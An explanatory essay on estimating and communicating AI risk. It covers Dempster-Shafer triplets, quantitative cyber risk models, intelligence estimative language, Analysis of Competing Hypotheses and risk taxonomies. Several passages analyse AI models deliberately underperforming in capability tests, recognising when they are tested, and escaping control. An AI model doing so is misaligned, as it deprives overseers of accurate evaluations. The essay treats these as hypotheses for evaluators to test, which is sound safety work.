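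The analyst then needs a rule for combining the triplets. Dempster's rule and Yager's rule are both for experts with independent evidence. Both multiply the experts' figures together, and both measure conflict by adding the products that pair one expert's figure for a catastrophe with the other's figure for no catastrophe. If the experts give a catastrophe 0.15 and 0.2, and neither admits any ignorance, the conflict is 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29. Yager's rule counts this 0.29 as ignorance, while Dempster's rule discards it and divides the remaining figures by 0.71 so that they add up to 1.

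Logarithmic pooling is for experts who have read the same evidence and interpreted it differently. It works somewhat like an average, so the opinions of two experts who read the same articles do not count as separate pieces of evidence.

| Treatment of the experts' remaining 85% and 80% | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 0.32 | 1 |
| All certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.04 | 0.04 |
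| All certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, with 30% reliability | Dempster | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, with 30% reliability | Yager | 0.08 | 0.59 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, with 30% reliability | Logarithmic pooling | 0.05 | 0.75 |

The same two statements can therefore produce a Belief anywhere from 0.03 to 0.32. Lohn considers this an important shortcoming. He acknowledges that the rules can give paradoxical results and that no rule is best in every case. The table is still a good argument for his main practical recommendation, which is to also ask experts who give a probability how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The analyst would then have much less to guess.

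Asking the extra questions could also show what people disagree about. Lohn cites a study in which one group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 0.001 and another at 0.25. Mathematically, both groups could have the same Belief, 0.0005, with triplets of [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] for the sceptics and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] for the concerned group. The concerned group would then differ from the sceptics only in seeing less evidence against a catastrophe. Lohn notes that the groups' stated reasons suggest their Beliefs did differ, but nobody asked them the questions that would settle it.

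One weakness of Plausibility as a guide to policy is that it is high for any outcome nobody has studied, because there is no evidence against it. Lohn thinks that alarmingly high figures may encourage stronger action on AI. But an unstudied benefit of AI would also have a high Plausibility, and officials could not tell from the figure alone whether the threat or the benefit deserves more money. Even with a triplet to describe the choice, they must still decide how much ignorance to accept before a release.

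Lohn names several other tools without working through them. They include fuzzy sets, which allow something to belong partly to a category, and probability boxes, which put upper and lower bounds on a range of probabilities. He mainly wants to describe and communicate risk better, which intelligence analysts try to do in words. He does not claim that any of these tools is more accurate than ordinary probability.

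### What the modellers have not solved

Lohn and several SaferAI staff co-wrote the paper by Jackson and colleagues, which came out of a workshop with 22 experts. Its list of unsolved problems therefore comes partly from people who build these models.

AI capabilities tend to improve together, but most current risk models treat them as independent. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection. Analysts can add links between quantities, but the number of possible pairs grows quickly, from ten with five quantities to 45 with ten. Each added link must also be estimated, and these estimates may add more uncertainty than they remove.

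If analysts study only some of the ways an attack could happen, their total risk estimate is effectively a lower bound. A company can use a lower bound to compare safeguards, but not to show that an AI model is safe enough to release. Adding detail does not necessarily help, because with poor data it can make a risk model look more accurate than it is.

The world also changes faster than the models. Most models describe one attack against fixed defences, although defenders adapt, sometimes during the attack. As criminals start to use AI routinely, it will also become harder to find out what they could do without it, which is the baseline the method needs.

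Jackson and colleagues worry that using AI to estimate the dangers of AI is circular, since the estimators are the same kind of system as those they assess. A more capable model might recognise the purpose of the questions and give biased answers.

Real-world data may not reveal any of these errors. SaferAI hopes that security companies would notice the largest effects its models predict, but it has not yet checked the models against real incidents. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* finds that data on cybercrime damage is too incomplete to directly show gradual increases due to AI. Such data could still disprove a predicted tenfold rise, but it may never be complete enough to test a predicted 20% rise.

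In response, modellers propose building several risk models with different assumptions and comparing them. Jackson and colleagues argue that two models could give very different totals for annual damage and still show that the same safeguard would help most. Analysts could also test parts of a model, for instance by predicting the result of a trial that measures how much AI helps novices. SaferAI hopes to publish its predictions before such trials in cybersecurity. Comparing risk models is useful for choosing between safeguards, but less so for deciding whether to release an AI model, because that decision depends on the total. Risk models that rely on the same benchmarks and the same few specialists may also give similar results because they share the same mistakes.

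A commenter on SaferAI's post raised a more basic objection. He suggested that cybersecurity experts would make better estimates if the analysts simply described the AI model to them and asked how much damage it would do in a year. The experts could then allow for things the calculation leaves out, such as criminals moving to profitable attacks and companies improving their defences. If experts agree on every step but not on the total, he argued, they must disagree with how the analysts combined the steps, and this disagreement isn't visible in the calculation.

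SaferAI replied that specialists find narrow questions easier and may each imagine a different attack when asked a broad one. It cited a textbook that refers to older research in which splitting up a question led to better estimates. It also acknowledged that it had not compared the two approaches for AI, and said it would like to use both. Using both seems right, because an overall estimate can include effects that nobody has modelled, while a step-by-step estimate lets a critic see exactly which figure to dispute.

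### Threats that divide into steps

This method suits cyberattacks best because they happen often enough to produce statistics and analysts already share a catalogue of the steps involved. Even Lohn thinks that techniques designed for randomness are often appropriate for cyberattacks, so he and SaferAI disagree less than they might seem to. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* takes a similar approach to programs that spread from computer to computer and destroy data. It divides the risk into what attackers can do, what they are willing to do and how much damage results. It finds that the main obstacle is developing a way to break into widely used software remotely without relying on a user's mistake, which is a specific capability developers can test for.

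Biological attacks also consist of steps, and SaferAI has begun to model them. But there have been few attacks to learn from, and there is no shared catalogue like the one for cyberattacks. Fewer people know both biology and AI well than know both cybersecurity and AI.

Loss of control is much harder to divide up. It has no baseline risk without AI to compare against, because the risk arises only when AI systems exist. The list of steps may also change while the event is under way, because an AI system that fails at one step may find a route that no analyst listed. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

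The test results might also be misleading. If a model deliberately underperforms in tests, analysts will underestimate many of its capabilities at once, and every estimate that depends on them will be too low. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* predicts that this kind of error, whether it comes from the model or from careless testing, will outweigh all the others.

In that paper, SaferAI still expected its method to work for loss of control, but in later replies to the commenter it described its approach to the subject as very different and "more qualitative in nature". The paper also does not claim to cover harms that build up through cascading effects over time, which seems to exclude gradual loss of control.

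Wisakanto and colleagues offer a compromise for risks with little or no history. Assessors place likelihood and severity in broad bands, each covering roughly a factor of ten, and record the assumptions behind each choice. This avoids false precision, but the uncertainty grows when analysts multiply bands. The product of three probabilities, each known only to within a factor of ten, could vary by a factor of 1,000. For loss of control, it may be more useful to estimate a single testable step, such as how often a shutdown command fails, without converting the result into a probability of catastrophe.

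## The case for intelligence methods: standard words, confidence levels and competing hypotheses

Intelligence analysts have worked for decades on a problem much like the one AI assessors now face. They judge what a foreign government can do and what it intends, while that government hides the evidence and sometimes fakes it. They rarely have enough similar cases to calculate rates, and officials often need an answer before anyone can know the truth. A developer deciding whether a model could escape its control likewise has no record of past catastrophes to count, and the model may behave differently when it can tell that someone is testing it.

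Advocates of intelligence methods argue that assessors can be rigorous without a numerical risk model. Assessors can use standard words for how likely an event is and state separately how good their evidence is. They can also compare several explanations of the same evidence, so they don't settle on the first one that fits.

Sherman Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) made the classic case for standard words. Kent, who had worked on the American government's main intelligence estimates for almost 14 years, began with an officer describing an aerial photograph. The officer says that there is a new airfield, that it is "almost certainly" military, and that the country will "probably" lengthen the runway eventually. The first statement is close to a fact. The second is a judgement about something knowable, and the evidence makes it about 90% likely. Nobody could know whether the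 third is true, because the country's leaders may not have decided yet.

AI risk reports contain the same mixture. "The model solved 30 of 40 hacking puzzles" is a fact. "It can almost certainly break into a small water utility's office network" is a judgement that more testing could confirm or refute. "Criminals will probably use it against water utilities within a year" is a prediction about decisions the criminals may not have made yet. If an assessor writes all three in the same tone, readers can't tell which one more testing could settle.

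### What "serious possibility" meant

In March 1951 an American intelligence estimate concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Kent what odds the phrase was meant to convey. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This shook the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

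Kent then asked the other members of the board what odds they had in mind when they agreed on the wording. One had meant about 20 to 80 and another 80 to 20, with the rest in between. This worried him more than the misunderstanding with the State Department. The board had produced 28 estimates before this one, and its members might have disagreed on the substance of those too without realizing it, because they had agreed on the words.

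"Serious possibility" was vague rather than ambiguous, since it didn't have two definite readings for an editor to choose between. To fix this, Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tied words to numbers. They first listed 11 phrases and assigned odds to each, but the distinctions were finer than the evidence could support. They then started from the odds and settled on five terms. "Almost certain" meant about 93%, give or take 6 points, and "probable" meant about 75%, give or take 12.

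This scale does not include "possible." Kent wanted analysts to reserve the word for important events that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds they could not estimate, and never to strengthen or weaken it with an adjective. He wrote that in a race with ten horses, it is possible for any of them to win, even the one with three legs. The odds against that horse are clear, so an analyst should give them instead of calling its win possible.

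In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which was a "possible" in this sense. The company gave no odds, which was reasonable after a few days of testing, and it took precautions. But Kent warned that readers stop noticing "possible" if analysts use it for many things of little consequence. OpenAI's "plausible" criterion has a similar weakness because it sets no minimum likelihood.

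Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called "poets", resisted. They thought an estimate of this kind could convey only a general impression, and one told him he was giving language a bogus precision. Their best argument was that many readers are poets too and won't notice that a writer has chosen "probable" with care. Kent admitted this was true and gave up on getting everyone to agree to a fixed vocabulary.

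*The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark's survey from the same year, found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions. An AI company that wrote "probable" would therefore risk less misunderstanding than one that wrote "serious possibility", even without a table of definitions.

### The modern scale

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the American intelligence agencies. Its rules for analysts, *Analytic Standards* (2015), also called Intelligence Community Directive 203, set out seven degrees of likelihood and let analysts choose between two sets of terms for them.

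| Chance | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

The directive strongly encourages analysts to stay within one set of terms. If they mix the two sets, they must tell readers that the paired terms mean the same thing. Readers still need the table because the meanings of the words have changed since 1964. Kent used "almost certainly" for a 90% chance that an airfield was military, but under the directive 90% is "very likely".

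Likelihood is the chance that an event will happen, whereas confidence reflects how good the analyst's evidence and reasoning are, including the quantity and quality of the sources. Analysts must not state a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The directive also requires them to distinguish evidence from assumptions and judgements, explain what would follow if an important assumption were wrong, and say whether their view has changed since the last report. Where appropriate, they should name indicators, which are observable signs that would change their judgement.

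An AI developer might write: "There is a serious possibility that this model could significantly assist attacks on critical infrastructure." This sentence doesn't specify who would attack, what they would achieve or by when. "Possibility" and "could" also express the same doubt twice, a habit Kent warned against. With invented figures, a version that follows the directive might read:

> Within a year of the model's release, a group with no experience of industrial equipment is likely (55–80%) to use it to break into a water utility's office network. Such a group is very unlikely (5–20%) to use it to cut off a city's water for a day or more. We have moderate confidence in the first judgement, because attackers near Monterrey did something similar with earlier models. We have low confidence in the second, because nobody has tested the model against a realistic copy of a treatment plant. Both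 judgements assume that the model's safeguards hold. We would raise the second probability if the model reached the pump controls in such a test.

The new version is longer, but critics can dispute each part of it. A security specialist might accept the first judgement and think the second far too low. After a year, people can also check what happened. One successful attack would not prove the second judgement wrong, since events with a 10% chance sometimes happen. But a company that made 50 such judgements could check whether the events happened about as often as it had estimated.

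How the company scores forecasts matters, because counting correct predictions rewards false certainty, as Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012) show in *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*. Suppose an analyst thinks an event has a 60% chance of happening. If she predicts that it will happen and gets one point for being right, her expected score is 0.6. If she gives an honest 60–40 forecast and earns the probability she gave to the actual outcome, her expected score is only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, so she does better by pretending to be sure. A standard solution is to penalise the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The honest forecast then has an expected penalty of 0.24, compared with 0.4 for the falsely certain one.

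The scale does not go below 1%, which is a serious limitation for AI. A one-in-5,000 yearly chance of helping someone to kill 1,000 people is far below its lowest band, and so are most of the risks that aviation regulators worry about. An assessor who called all of these "remote" would give the same name to risks that differ by a factor of thousands. Bands that each cover a factor of ten, like those of Wisakanto and colleagues, suit rare catastrophes better. The directive's scale is more useful for earlier questions in a threat model, such as whether an AI model has a certain capability or whether criminals will try to use it.

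### What "confidence" refers to

Analysts have found it hard to keep likelihood and confidence apart, even in documents that define both. A 2007 American intelligence estimate of Iran's nuclear programme explained the difference in its opening pages. It then judged "with high confidence" that Iran had halted its weapons programme in 2003, and "with moderate confidence" that Iran had not restarted it by the middle of 2007. Friedman and Zeckhauser counted 19 places in the key judgements where "confidence" conveyed how probable a statement was. The estimate never gave both a likelihood and a confidence level for the same judgement, so readers could not tell whether the chance that Iran was pursuing a weapon was closer to 20% or 60%.

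A developer would make the same mistake if it wrote, "We have moderate confidence that the model is below the High threshold." This could mean that the model is probably below the threshold, which might justify adding safeguards, or that the tests were only moderately good, which might justify running more of them.

The rules caused some of the confusion. A 2019 paper from the National Intelligence University, which ODNI released in 2024, points out that the 2007 version of the directive required confidence levels without defining them. Most agencies settled on high, moderate and low but disagreed about the criteria. All of them gave most weight to the quality of the sources. Some also considered how many assumptions the analyst had made, how hard the question was and whether someone might be trying to deceive the analyst. The 2015 version required analysts to put likelihood and confidence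 in separate sentences, but the confusion continued. The paper adds that most reports seem to default to "moderate".

These differences would matter a great deal in AI testing. Suppose a model does badly in 200 well-run tests of its hacking skills, but there are signs that it can recognise a test. An assessor who considers only the quantity and quality of the tests would have high confidence that the model is a poor hacker, while one who also considers possible deception might have low confidence. A regulator would then receive opposite confidence labels from two assessors who saw the same results and may both think the model is most likely a poor hacker.

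Likelihood and confidence are partly dependent, because an analyst with poor evidence can't justify being almost certain. The National Intelligence University paper gives two invented examples. It makes sense for an analyst to say with moderate confidence that Sylvania will "probably" invade Freedonia tomorrow. The paper calls it nonsensical to say with low confidence that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade.

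The rewritten statement about the water utility can call a successful attack very unlikely with low confidence, without making this mistake in reverse, if we treat confidence as a forecast of how much new information would change the estimate. Friedman and Zeckhauser use the word this way when they say that an analyst can be highly confident that a coin has a one-in-two chance of landing heads, because inspecting the coin would hardly change that estimate.

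On this reading, an estimate of 10% can go with low confidence. Suppose a realistic test would either raise the estimate to 60% or reduce it to zero. The chance of raising it must be one in six for the average to be 10%, because one-sixth of 60% is 10%. An estimate of 97% is less likely to change much. If a test would either confirm the event or reduce the estimate to 30%, the chance of a reduction can be only about 4%. That is why low confidence sounds absurd beside "almost certainly" but not beside "very unlikely (5–20%)". A developer could avoid the problem by dropping the label and writing, "One good test could raise this estimate to 60%."

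### Words, numbers and what analysts actually write

If an analyst must estimate a probability to choose the right word, she could report the number instead. The Defense Intelligence Agency tried this in January 1976, mainly because senior Defense Department officials had complained about vague phrases such as "it is believed". *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) reports that analysts added a percentage for how likely a judgement was to be right, and a letter from A to C for their confidence in the source material. The agency then asked 750 readers for their opinions, and 128 replied. Most liked the percentages, but there was little enthusiasm for the letters. The agency dropped the letters and kept the percentages for at least another year.

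This is useful evidence that officials will accept numbers, though five out of six readers did not reply, and those who did may have felt more strongly about the subject. The survey also measured what readers found useful, not whether they understood the estimates or made better decisions. The reaction to the letters suggests that readers learn little from a bare grade, and that a developer should give its reasons for low confidence.

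The experiment did not spread far. Friedman and Zeckhauser examined 379 declassified National Intelligence Estimates from 1964 to 1994 and found that only 16 expressed any probability in numbers, even counting phrases such as "close to even". Just over half considered a single possibility without explaining the alternatives. Only one, a 1990 estimate on the crisis in the Soviet Union, described more than two outcomes and gave a numerical probability for each.

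Analysts may not pay much attention to the modern scale either. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst who has written and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only "a tiny percentage" used it. Analysts often write "likely" and "unlikely", which are both on the scale, but apparently don't check the percentages. A reader who looks up "likely" in the table may therefore take it more precisely than the writer intended.

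The former analyst proposes a scale of four terms, arguing that people can't forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points. This overstates the precision the directive requires, since only the bands at the two ends are that narrow and "likely" covers 25 points. The proposed scale also uses "possible" for 30–50%, which would break Kent's rule. But the former analyst is probably right that busy people will not use a tool they find cumbersome, and AI safety teams are busy too.

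Fewer terms would also discard information. On the existing scale, a 6% risk and a 19% risk are both "very unlikely", although the second is about three times as large, a difference that could decide whether a safeguard is worth its cost. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) cites research on a large geopolitical forecasting tournament to support the view that coarse categories tend to make judgements less accurate. The sensible compromise is to print a number or a range beside the word, which serves both readers who prefer words and those who need to calculate expected damage.

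### Explaining a low test score

Standard words help an assessor report a judgement but not reach one. Intelligence agencies teach "structured analytic techniques" to help analysts reach judgements. One of the best known is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which the CIA analyst Richards Heuer developed to stop analysts from looking only for evidence that supports their favourite explanation.

Suppose a developer tests whether its new model can shut down a simulated water plant, and the model gets a low score. The obvious explanation is that the model cannot do it. But the testers may have given it poor tools or instructions, or it may have held back, deliberately doing worse than it could. The testers then give the model a short round of further training on similar tasks, and its score jumps. The method has eight steps:

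1. List the possible explanations. Here they are "cannot do it", "poorly tested" and "held back".
2. List the important evidence, which is the low score and the later jump.
3. Draw a table with the explanations as columns and the evidence as rows. Rate each piece of evidence from −2, if it is highly inconsistent with an explanation, to 2, if it is highly consistent. The low score fits all three explanations. The jump fits the second and third but is highly inconsistent with the first, since a short round of training would rarely teach a model a skill that it lacked.
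4. Remove evidence that does not help to choose between the explanations. The low score goes.
5. Add up the negative ratings and ignore the positive ones. "Cannot do it" gets −2 and the others get 0, so it is the least likely.
6. Check whether the conclusion depends on a few doubtful ratings. This one depends on the training having been too short to teach the skill.
7. Report the conclusions. Two explanations remain, and the evidence does not separate them.
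8. Name future observations that would support or undermine the conclusions.

The fifth step is the strangest, because it counts only the evidence against each explanation. In an example from Mandel and colleagues, an explanation that is highly consistent with four pieces of evidence and highly inconsistent with one scores −2. A rival with almost no evidence in its favour and one mild inconsistency scores −1, so it wins. The rule may come from the philosopher Karl Popper's idea that scientists can refute a universal claim but never prove it. One black swan refutes "all swans are white". But few claims about a particular country or AI model are universal, so one inconsistent fact seldom refutes them.

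A British handbook tells analysts to ask how likely the evidence would be if each explanation were true. An assessor who answers with numbers can apply Bayes' rule, which multiplies each explanation's starting probability by the likelihood of the evidence under it, then scales the results to add up to 100%. The likelihoods here are invented, and the assessor starts with all three explanations equally probable.

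| | Cannot do it | Poorly tested | Held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Likelihood of a low score | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Probability after the low score | 35% | 31% | 35% |
| Likelihood of a jump after further training | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Probability after both findings | 4% | 45% | 51% |

For "cannot do it", the two likelihoods multiply to 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. For the others, the products are 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 and 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The three products add up to 1.235, and dividing each by this total gives the last row.

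The low score hardly changes the probabilities because all three explanations predict it. A company that published only the low score would be giving weak evidence that its model was safe, since a dangerous model would score that low almost as often as a safe one. The jump is much more informative because it is 14 times as likely under either of the other two explanations as under "cannot do it".

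But the jump doesn't distinguish poor testing from holding back. The small lead of "held back" comes entirely from the difference between 0.9 and 0.8 in the first finding, and nobody could defend estimates that precise. The testers need a result that is much more likely under one explanation than the other. They could give the original model, without the extra training, better tools and clearer instructions. Suppose this has a 0.8 chance of raising the score if the problem was poor testing, 0.2 if the model held back and 0.05 if it cannot do the task. If the score rises, the probability of poor testing goes up to 78%. If it does not, the probability that the model held back goes up to 77%. The developer can do this calculation before running any test, and choose the test that would change its mind the most.

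The result also depends on the training having been short. If it was long enough to have a 0.4 chance of teaching the model a missing skill, the final probabilities become 23%, 36% and 41%, and "cannot do it" is plausible again. The sixth step of Heuer's method is meant to catch this kind of dependence on a single assumption.

The starting probabilities matter even more, and the method gives no guidance on them. Most assessors would probably start by thinking that a model is less likely to hold back than to lack a skill. If they start with 60% for "cannot do it", 35% for "poorly tested" and 5% for "held back", the same two findings change these to 11%, 77% and 12%. Two assessors could therefore agree on every piece of evidence and still disagree about whether the model is probably deceiving them, but they would know that the disagreement came from their views on how common such deception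 is.

Friedman and Zeckhauser object to the word "competing". An analyst who looks for the single best explanation may neglect an unlikely one with serious consequences. For example, a 12% chance that a model is hiding its abilities would cast doubt on all its other test results. Friedman and Zeckhauser would keep all the explanations, give each a probability, and let the decision-maker weigh the consequences. The method also assumes that the explanations exclude one another, but more than one may be true. Testers can use poor tools on a model that is also hiding its abilities, and a careful assessor would add this combination as a fourth column.

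### Trials of the method on analysts

Intelligence agencies adopted Analysis of Competing Hypotheses with little evidence that it worked. Mandel and colleagues tested it on 50 British analysts, who had an average of 14 months of experience. They randomly assigned half to learn and use the method, and let the other half work however they liked. All the analysts then read about a captured man who belonged to one of four invented tribes. They were told each tribe's share of the population, how common each of 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, was in each tribe, and which characteristics the man had. If the characteristics are independent, Bayes' rule gives a 46% chance that he belonged to the most likely tribe.

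Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, examined the written work of the same 50 analysts. The two papers therefore describe one experiment, and the second does not independently confirm the first.

| | Used the method | Did not use it |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the probabilities | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
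| Chose the likeliest tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Took account of the tribes' shares of the population | 12% | 52% |
| Final conclusion matched the analyst's own workings | 64% | 100% |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 60% | 4% |

The method did not make the analysts more accurate. The group without it had a lower average error, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.14), so the experiment does not show that the method does harm. A large benefit on this task is unlikely, since the plausible effects ranged from reducing the average error by 0.02 to increasing it by 0.11. Neither group did well compared with random answers, which would have had an average error of 0.33.

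Analysts who used the method were much better at judging which characteristics were informative, but this did not lead to better answers. They were also far more likely to check their assumptions. For the AI model with the low score, an analyst who did so would find that the assessment depended entirely on how long the extra training had lasted.

The results on consistency are more damaging to the method, because agencies value it partly for making an analyst's reasoning easier to follow. More than a third of the analysts who used it reached a conclusion that did not match their own table. Dhami and colleagues could check only 16 of the 25 analysts in the comparison group, but all 16 were consistent. An AI developer that published such a table to support its conclusions might mislead outsiders about how its staff reached them.

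According to the critics, defenders of the method object that real intelligence problems are never this tidy. Analysts don't receive exact percentages, a full list of explanations and a prisoner who has taken a truth serum. The critics reply that a method that fails on an easy problem is unlikely to succeed on a hard one.

This reply is only partly convincing. The method may help most when analysts would otherwise overlook an explanation. The experiment could not test this because it named all four tribes, and nearly everyone in both groups listed them all. In AI testing, the most serious mistake may be failing to ask whether the model held back, and requiring testers to write down several explanations might prevent it. Also, only five of the 25 trained analysts followed the method's odd rule of counting just the inconsistent evidence, while most of the others sensibly added up all the evidence.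 The experiment therefore shows how well the method works when newly trained analysts use it without strictly following that rule.

Two simple corrections worked much better than the method. Mandel and colleagues first adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100%, which reduced the average error across both groups from 0.23 to 0.15. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts reduced it further, to 0.09, and averaging just three gave most of that benefit. Averaging random answers reduced their error by a similar amount, so some of this improvement is less impressive than it looks. But averaging also made the analysts' answers better at ranking the tribes, which it did not do for random answers.

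An AI developer could copy this with little effort. Three assessors would separately estimate the probability of each explanation for the low score. If one assessor gave 60%, 50% and 40%, which add up to 150%, the developer would divide each figure by 1.5 to get 40%, 33% and 27%. It would then average the three assessors' results. Averaging would not correct a mistake that all three had made, such as believing the extra training was shorter than it was, so they should write down their assumptions before anyone calculates an average.

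### Likelihood and confidence in AI rules

SaferAI's cyber study and Lohn's triplets already separate likelihood from the quality of the evidence. The definitions that trigger duties are less exact, because neither OpenAI's "meaningful risk" nor SB 53's "material" risk specifies a probability or a standard of evidence. A company and a regulator could agree that a risk is material while one has 2% in mind and the other 30%, much as the members of Kent's board agreed on "serious possibility" but meant different odds.

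Legislators could ask for better reports without changing those definitions. A developer's summary of its risk assessment could give a range for each main judgement, explain in a separate sentence how good the evidence is, and list the explanations its staff considered for each low test score. Developers could do this without a full numerical risk model, so it would be possible even for loss of control, where such models are weakest.

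Standard words would not make assessors independent. To limit bias, ODNI also forbids analysts from letting policy preferences influence their judgements, requires agencies to review their analysts' work regularly, and has an official who hears complaints about bias. American analysts also do not work for the governments they assess, whereas a developer's safety staff work for the company that wants to release the model. Those staff could follow every rule about wording and still choose "unlikely" when an outsider would have chosen "likely".

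Companies also have a legal reason to stay vague. If a developer writes that a fatal attack has a 5–20% chance and one then happens, lawyers for the victims can argue that the developer foresaw the harm. "We cannot rule out misuse" is much safer to publish. A law requiring percentages might have to protect developers who give honest estimates. Otherwise, they would have a strong incentive to choose the lowest number they could defend.

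## Whether taxonomies and assessors sort the same threats alike

A law that makes developers report a loss of control works only if two competent people reading about the same incident usually agree on whether it was one. Company thresholds, severity bands and intelligence-style judgements depend on similar agreement. Researchers have proposed new categories far more often than they have tested whether people apply them consistently. Much of the best evidence on consistency comes from software security.

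### Accident, misuse and structure

In 2019 the researchers Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe proposed one of the best-known divisions of AI risk by adding structural risk to the existing categories of accidents and misuse. An accident happens when a system does something its makers or users did not intend, and misuse happens when someone uses a system to cause harm. Structural risk comes from the way AI changes the situation that people and institutions are in. For example, two rival developers may each cut testing short because they fear the other will release first. This makes a dangerous release more likely, even though nobody intends harm and no system has malfunctioned.

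One event can easily fit all three categories. Suppose the four beginners tell a model to shut down a water plant for an hour so they can demand a ransom. The model misreads a setting and releases far too much chlorine, which the beginners did not want. The developer has skipped a round of tests to keep up with a competitor, and the utility no longer employs anyone who can run the plant by hand. The attack is misuse, the chlorine release is an accident, and the skipped tests and missing staff are structural, so an official who had to choose one category could justify any of them.

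Zwetsloot and Dafoe could accept that one attack fits all three labels (misuse, accident and structure), because they offered structure as a further perspective on the causes of harm. Accounts of accidents and misuse tend to cover only the last step before the damage. An investigator can use the three labels to ask who meant harm, what malfunctioned and what made both more likely, and each answer suggests a different safeguard. The labels are less reliable for counting attacks, since the same attack could appear in the statistics once or three times.

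### What a count of risks measures

Counts also depend on how finely the risks are divided. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) lists each risk named in eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China, and in 16 policies from nine AI companies. It groups similar risks into 314 detailed categories, then into 45 broader ones, then 16, then four. Any of these could be quoted as the number of AI risks in the policies.

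Small differences in wording can add categories even when no new danger has appeared. OpenAI's policy restricted tailored legal, medical and financial advice without a qualified professional. Google's policy for its Gemma models had a similar rule but also mentioned accounting and government services, so the researchers recorded two more categories. They left out the companies' safety frameworks because they wanted prohibitions they could compare with binding government rules. Their 314 categories therefore describe what users may not do with a model, rather than which capabilities would lead a company to withhold it.

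The AI Risk Repository, based at MIT, collects other people's lists. To build it, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (*The AI Risk Repository*, 2024) searched the literature systematically and asked experts what the search had missed. The March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents, up from 967 risks from 43 documents in an earlier one. The total grew because the team added 31 documents, so the increase doesn't show that AI had become more dangerous. The total also includes both broad categories, such as privacy risks, and their subcategories. Since the team recorded risks as each document presented them, a risk that ten documents describe can appear ten times.

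The team sorts each risk in two ways, because some authors write about how a risk arises and others about the harm that results. The first taxonomy covers causes:

- whether a human or an AI system causes the risk
- whether the outcome is intentional
- whether it occurs before or after the system's release.

The second has seven domains, such as misinformation, malicious use and AI system safety, which divide into 24 subdomains.

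The causal categories do not overlap, partly because each question has an "other" option for unclear or mixed cases. On the question of who causes the risk, coders chose "other" for 21% of the risks. The domains overlap more. An AI-assisted attack on a water plant fits the subdomain for cyberattacks and mass harm, but the model's hacking skill also fits the one for dangerous capabilities, so coders had to pick the most relevant subdomain.

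In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) used the language model GPT-4o to sort the repository's risks into the seven domains. Its choice of domain matched the human coders' 83% of the time. The researchers examined the mismatches and concluded that many were not clearly errors. One of these involved the risk that people use an ideal system for a purpose its creators did not intend. The human coders put this risk under AI system safety, while GPT-4o put it under malicious use.

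A threat that fits one taxonomy may have no category in another. Slattery and colleagues found that the average document covered only eight of their 24 subdomains, with a range of one to 20. Only 7% of the documents covered risks from several AI systems interacting. Someone using one of the others would have no category for an incident in which two companies' systems triggered each other.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026), which compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, is unusually open about overlap between the threats. It lists prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a model instructions that make it misbehave, separately from indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides the instructions in something the model will read, such as an email. The authors say that, for insurance purposes, the two almost always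 occur together. They kept them separate so that insurers could trace each threat back to the security catalogues they already use, and because threats that look alike to a security engineer can fall under different policies. They acknowledge that the figure of 55 partly reflects how finely they divided the threats.

Percentages also depend on how a catalogue divides threats. Suppose insurers cover four of the ten threats in a catalogue, or 40%. If an editor splits one of the covered threats into five, insurers then cover eight of 14, or 57%, without selling any new policies. Leung and colleagues report that insurers claim to cover 52.7% of the threat–product pairs on which they take a public position. That figure would change if Leung and colleagues merged the threats they describe as overlapping.

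### How much agreement is more than chance

Two people may apply the same taxonomy differently. The simplest test is to give them the same cases and count how often they choose the same label, but this can be very misleading when one label is rare.

Suppose two raters each read 100 incident reports and label 20 of them "loss of control". They agree on 80 of the 100.

| | Second rater: loss of control | Second rater: something else |
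|---|---|---|
| First rater: loss of control | 10 | 10 |
| First rater: something else | 10 | 70 |

Most of the 80% agreement comes from incidents that neither rater labelled as loss of control. At least one rater used the label for 30 incidents, but both used it for only ten of those. A rater who never used the label would also have agreed with the first rater 80% of the time.

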